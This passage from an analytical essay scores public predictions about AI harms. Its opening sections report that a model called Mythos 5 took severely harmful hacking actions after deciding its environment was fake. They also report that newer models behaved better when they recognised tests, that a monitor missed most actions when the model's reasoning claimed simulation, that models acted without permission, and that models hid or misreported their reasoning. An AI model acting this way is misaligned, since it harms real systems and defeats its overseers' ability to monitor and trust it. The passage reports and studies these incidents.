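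In Anthropic's 150 replays of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, and each time it had written that something about the situation was fake. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, which probably raised the rate. The replays also really were simulations, so the model was right, and a defender of the original explanation could fairly object to the percentages on that ground. But the objection doesn't excuse the original incidents, because those systems were real and the model had strong evidence of it.

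Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of these replays. UK AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing tests, and that part would not carry over to real work.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real. When the company later reran that situation, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

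Anthropic's judgment of the AISI case also became harsher. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely. In October it described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

### What the tests before release missed

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that combined an impossible task with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real or simulated.

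Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only one was trained with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

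Monitoring also had a weakness. When Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the transcript of the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, which included repeated statements that the environment was simulated. If the monitoring behind the April figures for Mythos Preview had the same weakness, those figures were too low.

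Anthropic's July statement and AISI's August statement both came within three months of Mythos 5's release, so they count as danger judgments. Few of the statements predicted how much damage agents would do.

| Speaker | Claim | Behavior | Damage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Its summer 2025 models pose no significant risk of catastrophic sabotage | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | The incidents involved other models, and the claim concerns a rare event with no end date |
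| METR, early 2026 | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Partly borne out | No prediction | Hundreds acted together without permission, but in runs that OpenAI had started |
| METR, early 2026 | Agents could not make such deployments robust against shutdown | Cannot be scored | No prediction | Many agents' runs ended for unknown reasons, so this was no test of an active shutdown |
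| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview very rarely gets around restrictions | Cannot be scored | No prediction | None of the summer's incidents is known to have involved that model |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Partly borne out | No prediction | The open connection made the attacks possible, but Anthropic later found serious faults in the models |
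| AISI, August 2026 | There is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests | Partly borne out | No prediction | Anthropic later disclosed cases from internal use, but they were milder |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use | Cannot be scored | No prediction | Nobody has published a count of unauthorized actions by customers' agents |

### Pauses and a lawsuit

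Anthropic paused its hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It reported this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Because a pause slows a company in its race with competitors, it is better evidence of concern than a public statement.

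California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew before July.

### The fear about unreleased models

On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), the sources said these models had been hard or even impossible to control in internal tests and had sometimes hidden how they reached an answer or given a misleading account of it. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models.

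Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that others thought the problems could be fixed. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. Several of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models, which supports Anthropic's last point.

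The employees' fear doesn't meet the definition of a danger judgment, because the speakers are anonymous, most of the wording is the reporters' and nobody has released the models. It is also unclear how many employees "many" refers to. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

If either company releases one of these models, the most useful evidence would be how many unauthorized actions its agents take per million hours of work, and how severe they are, compared with earlier models on similar tasks. A release without serious incidents might not prove the employees wrong, because the company might have retrained the model or added safeguards after November.

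Even if the companies keep the models to themselves, outside investigators could spend much longer than METR's six days examining complete internal records, including failed attempts. They could test the claim about hidden reasoning by giving a model tasks where they know what influenced its answer, then checking whether its written reasoning mentions that influence.

The companies could also ask all their technical staff, anonymously, for the probability that a model would cause a specified harm within a year of release. If a company then released the model without major changes, anyone could calculate the staff's Brier scores a year later.

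## Errors that recur across the cases

The table lists fifteen claims from the preceding cases, all published within about three months of a release. A dash means the speaker made no prediction on that dimension. The "kind" column gives the grade for claims about what a model can do.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind | Timing | Scale | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feb 2019 | People could use models like GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, faked posts and phishing | Borne out | Not borne out | Cannot be scored | – |
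| Howard | Feb 2019 | Machine prose could drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter | Partly borne out | – | Not borne out | Not borne out |
| OpenAI | May 2020 | Misuse of GPT-3 by less skilled people is not immediate | – | Partly borne out | – | – |
| Marcus and Davis | Aug 2020 | Such systems learn about words but not about the world | Not borne out for later models | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Nov 2022 | ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible false answers | Borne out | Borne out | Cannot be scored | – |
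| Marche | Dec 2022 | AI will upend the student essay, and academia will take ten years to face it | Partly borne out | Not borne out | – | – |
| Marcus | Dec 2022 | A death will be tied to a chatbot in 2023 | Borne out, if a public link is enough | Borne out, on the same reading | – | – |
| Marcus | Feb 2023 | People will produce misinformation on a massive scale, a disaster in the making | Borne out | – | Partly borne out | Cannot be scored |
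| OpenAI | Mar 2023 | GPT-4 probably cannot yet copy itself and gather resources | Borne out | Cannot be scored | – | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mar 2023 | The pause letter depicts AI as much more powerful than it is | Partly borne out for GPT-4, not for later models | – | – | – |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Jul 2023 | In two to three years models may supply the missing knowledge for biological attacks, and many more people could carry them out | Partly borne out | Partly borne out | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
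| Anthropic | May 2025 | It cannot rule out that Opus 4 significantly helps novices make such weapons | Borne out | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview out-hacks nearly everyone; such skills will soon spread and could make attacks far more frequent and destructive | Borne out on exploits, partly on finding flaws | Partly borne out | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Schneier | Jun 2026 | Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws | Partly borne out | – | – | – |
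| Anthropic | Jul 2026 | Its agents' attacks were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Partly borne out | – | – | – |

Fourteen claims can be scored on kind, seven on timing, two on scale and one on severity. People said what might go wrong and sometimes when, but they hardly ever said how widespread or serious it would be. Even a large bias about scale or severity would therefore be very hard to detect here.

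### Too soon, or about the wrong model

OpenAI's 2019 warning is the clearest case of a harm expected too soon. Anthropic's April 2026 prediction that hacking skills would soon spread is a weaker case because it was partly right.

The other claims about timing don't fit this pattern. Marcus forecast a death and named the right year, at least on the generous reading. OpenAI's warning about false answers described a fault that ChatGPT already had. OpenAI's reassurance in 2020 erred, if at all, in the opposite direction. Amodei's window was about right for knowledge as measured by written tests. Marche was wrong about how fast universities would react, which is separate from how fast the harm would come.

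A related suspicion is that people judge a model by what its successors will do. Clark described this habit in 2024, recalling how GPT-2 had looked from inside OpenAI: "we saw all the successors to it that could be built". People who do this tend to name the right harm but expect it too early and blame the wrong model. OpenAI's 2019 row therefore supports both suspicions, but it is one mistake and shouldn't count twice. Howard's claim also fits, though he said openly that he meant the technology. OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT and GPT-4, Anthropic's about Opus 4 and Schneier's about Mythos were all about those models, not their successors.

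A longer list of predictions gives little support to the idea that dangers generally arrive later than predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how AI might develop and escape human control over the following years. *AI 2027 tracker* follows 53 of its predictions and rates 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. Most of the rest are still emerging or can't yet be tested. The tracker describes some risks as arriving early. Its main example is Mythos Preview, because the scenario placed a model with such hacking skills in early 2027.

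But FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, compares Mythos Preview with a passage set in late 2025, in which learning to code also makes an earlier fictional model "a good hacker". Mythos Preview was a few months late by that comparison. The grade depends on which fictional model the grader thinks Mythos Preview resembles.

### Whether people overstated severity

Only Howard's claim clearly supports this suspicion, since machine-written prose has not drowned out other speech. The warnings from Marcus of "disaster", from Amodei of large-scale attacks and from Anthropic of more destructive ones can't be scored, so they aren't evidence either way.

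Clark has admitted that the misuses of GPT-2 were less significant than he and his colleagues had expected. This is some further support, but it concerns their private expectations, not anything in the 2019 announcement.

There is also some evidence of the opposite error. At ChatGPT's launch, for example, OpenAI did not mention the risk that users would come to depend on it. The table does not include such omissions because it lists only claims, and any list of this kind will make people look more alarmist than they were.

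### Attackers and ordinary users

Six or seven of the claims are about criminals, propagandists or other attackers, and three are about ordinary use: OpenAI's on false answers, Marche's on essays and Marcus's on a death. Those three held up about as well as the others. People who considered ordinary use could foresee some of the harm, but fewer people considered it. None of the fifteen claims mentions emotional dependence or the low-grade text that people publish for advertising money.

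A much larger comparison suggests the opposite. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 37,401 mentions of risks by developers uploading models to Hugging Face with 967 risks named in academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents, most of them known from news reports.

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
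|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | not given here | 27% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

According to these figures, developers overlook deliberate misuse. The difference is partly due to which developers are counted. Those in Rao and colleagues' study range from large companies to hobbyists, while OpenAI and Anthropic employ people to think about attackers. Many developers in the study also copied their risk sections from somebody else's model, so a few popular texts are counted thousands of times.

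The incident figures are also biased toward harms that make the news. A swindle has a victim, a culprit and a date, so a journalist can report it. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends because of a chatbot rarely makes the news, and Rao and colleagues warn that slow harms go unrecorded. The 2% for overreliance is therefore probably too low. The suspicion that people foresee attackers better holds for the leading companies' early statements, but not for developers in general.

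### Weaknesses that did not last

Marcus and Davis are the best example of writers treating a present weakness as a lasting limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the pause letter also weakened as models improved, but they were describing the AI of 2023 and did not claim it would stay the same.

Many specialists shared the belief behind such claims. Bowman cites a spring 2022 survey in which 51% of language researchers agreed that some important practical problems would require experts to build in strong assumptions, such as rules of grammar. The statement covered only "some" problems, so later progress hasn't refuted it, but the result shows that many researchers doubted that larger models trained on more text would be enough.

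Developers mostly avoided this error. OpenAI said in 2020 that misuse by unskilled people was not "immediate" and in 2023 that GPT-4 could not "yet" copy itself. These qualifications were wise, but they carried no risk because they didn't commit the company to a date. Marcus and Davis took a risk by saying what kind of thing such systems could never learn, and critics who make such claims will sometimes be wrong.

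### Developers on their own systems

Three claims are about how a company's own model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI was right that ChatGPT gave false answers and that GPT-4 could not spread by itself. Anthropic's agents wrote that they believed they were in a simulation, and in July 2026 Anthropic was too confident in accepting this as the explanation for their attacks.

Only one of the three judgments was wrong, which is too few to show a pattern, but that error may matter more than the two successes. The successful judgments were easier to make, because false answers were easy to observe and GPT-4 lacked the skill to copy itself, whatever its tendencies were. Anthropic's judgment was the only one that tried to explain why a capable agent had done harm, and the company's own experiments undermined it within weeks. As models gain skills, developers will have to make more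 judgments of this harder kind.

### Developers, academic critics and commentators

Developers made eight of the fifteen claims and have the best record. Of their seven claims about a kind of harm or an ability, four were borne out and three were partly borne out. They had tested the models, often for months, but they also hedged with phrases such as "sometimes", "probably not yet" and "cannot rule out", which make a claim hard to get wrong.

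The academic critics made four claims, which ranged from fully right to wrong. Marcus contributed to three. He was good at identifying harms but poor at judging what later models would be able to do. Both follow from his conviction that language models are unreliable, which helped him foresee that they would mislead people but made it harder for him to believe that they would prove theorems.

The three commentators were each partly right about the kind of harm or ability. Howard is an expert on language models, Schneier on security and Marche on literature, so there is little point in averaging their judgments. Howard's claim is the most vivid in the table, and a reporter is more likely to print a claim like that than his careful, correct estimate of the cost of copying GPT-2.

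### Exaggerating to impress, reassuring to sell

Critics have long accused AI companies of exaggerating danger because a dangerous product sounds powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) makes this accusation about warnings of extinction. The technology critic Paris Marx says the exaggeration is also aimed at investors in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the practice "criti-hype" and blames journalists who repeat round numbers without asking for evidence.

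Jones is right to ask for evidence, but he also objects that the predicted disasters have not happened. A few weeks without a disaster can't refute one of the forecasts he criticizes, an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years.

In another version of the charge, the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Ingram in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to a company's advantage, for instance by making them so expensive to follow that smaller rivals give up. Clark's 2024 essay fits this theory poorly. Though he was by then a leading figure at Anthropic, he wrote that he was increasingly at odds with proposals to license AI developers and to make it harder to release large open models, both of which could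 have hurt Anthropic's competitors.

*Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview before it was ready, to excite investors ahead of a share sale. The post replies to Rob Wiblin, who thought that withholding the model cost Anthropic enormous revenue but didn't explain his figure. Neither side could see the company's accounts or release plans.

Amodei has replied to the related complaint that AI leaders' warnings have turned the public against AI. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed "a crisis of trust" going back decades and doubted that cheerful advertising would help. If the public does dislike AI, frightening people is a poor way to attract customers, though it may still impress investors or governments. Axios offers a less cynical reason why the warnings sound suspicious, which is that employees are reacting to models outsiders haven't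 seen while their companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to build stronger ones.

Companies are accused both of exaggerating danger and of playing it down to keep selling. The charge of exaggeration fits OpenAI's 2019 warning, Amodei's testimony, and Anthropic's statements about Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. The charge of playing down danger fits OpenAI's statement, published shortly before it opened GPT-3 to outside users, that misuse of the model was not immediate; its reassurance about GPT-4; and Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 attacks. Only OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT gave false answers fits neither charge, since it made the product look neither powerful nor safe.

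Together the two charges explain seven of the developers' eight claims, but this is weak support for them. If alarming statements are publicity and calming ones are salesmanship, almost nothing a company says could count against the theory. A better test is whether the claims failed in the direction the supposed motive predicts. OpenAI's 2019 timing and Anthropic's explanation in July 2026 both did. But outside tests confirmed the claim about Mythos Preview's exploits, and GPT-4 never copied itself. OpenAI and Anthropic also published the evidence against their own two failed claims, which doesn't prove they were sincere at first but is hard to explain as marketing.

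### Larger samples, with numbers

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these difficulties because the organizers fix the questions in advance and every participant has to give a number. In the most relevant tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-range questions.

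By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
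| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each percentage were one person's forecast, the average Brier score would be 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. These scores exaggerate how bad the forecasters were, because they come from four related questions on which AI surprised nearly everyone. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

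The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green hydrogen. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So their error about AI wasn't simply a habit of expecting little to change.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would do well on danger judgments, because someone who predicts after every release that there will be no catastrophe will be right until one happens.

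Forecasters in several other samples also underestimated AI's abilities. Progress overtook the forecasts in the 2021 competition within a year. Participants had expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

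It is less clear who underestimates most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts did worse than forecasters, but in the 2022 tournament forecasters did worse than experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds that a panel of superforecasters made the largest underestimates in the 2021 competition. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts over 18 months and found that it was mainly the heads of AI companies who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18. This gives some support to the view that developers expect things too soon, but dismissing their forecasts as salesmanship would have led to a larger error.

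### Forecasts of harm

These results all concern ability. Forecasts of harm are much rarer, and the closest to a scored set of them is in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. They were asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own danger ratings during 2025.

| OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
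|---|---|---|
| Hacking: from low to medium | 60% | Raised |
| Model autonomy: from low to medium | 65% | Raised |
| Biological and similar weapons: from medium to high | 30% | Raised |

The forecasters' Brier score on these three questions is 0.26, about what they would have got by saying 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no answer. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people make weapons. That goes too far, because they were predicting OpenAI's rating, and OpenAI first applied the "high" rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A forecaster could have correctly doubted that novices would succeed in a laboratory and still have predicted the wrong rating.

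The forecasters also underestimated how well models would score on a test of hacking skill, predicting a top score of 62% when the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI's author guesses from their written reasons that many expected companies to avoid reporting scores that made a model look dangerous. The companies reported them anyway, which is modest evidence against the accusation that they hide danger to sell their models, but is equally consistent with the accusation that they like to look powerful.

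In other respects these worried forecasters overestimated the reaction to AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

More forecasts of harm now exist, but they can't be scored for years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. We also can't use forecasters' records on short-range questions to decide whom to trust about such events. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term catastrophe.

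### What a number adds to a quotation

In 2022 the typical expert gave AI nearly four times the chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025 that the typical superforecaster did, and so deserves a better score. But both might have said, "I doubt that AI will win a mathematics gold medal by 2025", and judged on that quotation alone, they would be equally wrong.

Numerical estimates also let readers see what would change someone's mind. Biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain skills, which shows how much they thought those skills mattered. Amodei's "substantial risk" could mean 0.3%, 1.5% or 20%.

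With enough numerical forecasts, scorers can also check calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A statement that something "could" happen can't be used in this check. Neither can a clear prediction without a number, but it can still be graded. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Although it graded itself, it could reach a verdict on every prediction because it had written them to be checked.

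### Why some warnings look overstated

Warnings may look overstated because safeguards worked, because misuse went unnoticed, or because people remember the boldest statements. None of these explains all the doubtful cases.

Safeguards can't explain why GPT-2's misuses came late, because the full model was public from November 2019. They also do little to explain the lack of biological attacks by novices in 2025, since novices with unfiltered models did no better in the laboratory. They may have helped with Mythos Preview, where the partners repaired some flaws early, but the attack figures don't show how much. Spam filters did limit machine-written text, but Howard had predicted they couldn't, so their success counts against his prediction.

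Undetected misuse is a good explanation for the lack of recorded harm where each incident is small, as with phishing, so OpenAI's 2019 warning may have been less premature than it looks. It is a poor explanation for the absence of mass deaths, or for the apparent failure of Howard's claim that machine text would drown out human writing, because people would notice either.

Selective memory probably has the largest effect on how alarmist the record as a whole appears. It determines which wrong claims people still discuss, though it doesn't make them wrong. The table is also selective, because its fifteen claims illustrate different kinds of error. The share of them that failed is therefore not an estimate of how often such statements fail in general.

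### How little fifteen claims can establish

Suppose that 12 of the 15 claims had overstated the danger and three had understated it. If speakers had no bias, so that each claim was equally likely to err either way, a result at least that lopsided would occur with a probability of

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 1.8%.

The four terms in the numerator are the number of ways that 12, 13, 14 or all 15 claims could be overstatements. Most people would conclude from a probability of 1.8% that there was a bias.

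But that calculation treats the claims as independent. Eleven of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Marcus, and several rest on the same belief, such as that criminals will quickly adopt whatever works. Suppose the fifteen claims rest on five beliefs, with three claims depending entirely on each. Twelve overstatements then mean that four of the five beliefs were too alarming. If each belief were as likely to be too alarming as not, the probability of at least four being so would be (5 + 1) / 2⁵, or about 19%, so the twelve overstatements are weak evidence of a tendency to overstate danger.

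The real table is much less lopsided. OpenAI in 2019 and Howard clearly overstated something, while Marcus and Davis, Narayanan and Kapoor (as regards later models) and Anthropic in July 2026 understated something. This two-to-three split is consistent with speakers having no common bias or a fairly strong one. If 70% of all such errors were overstatements, a random sample of five would still include two or fewer overstatements about 16% of the time.

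Detecting a moderate bias takes far more data. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. It found that the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).
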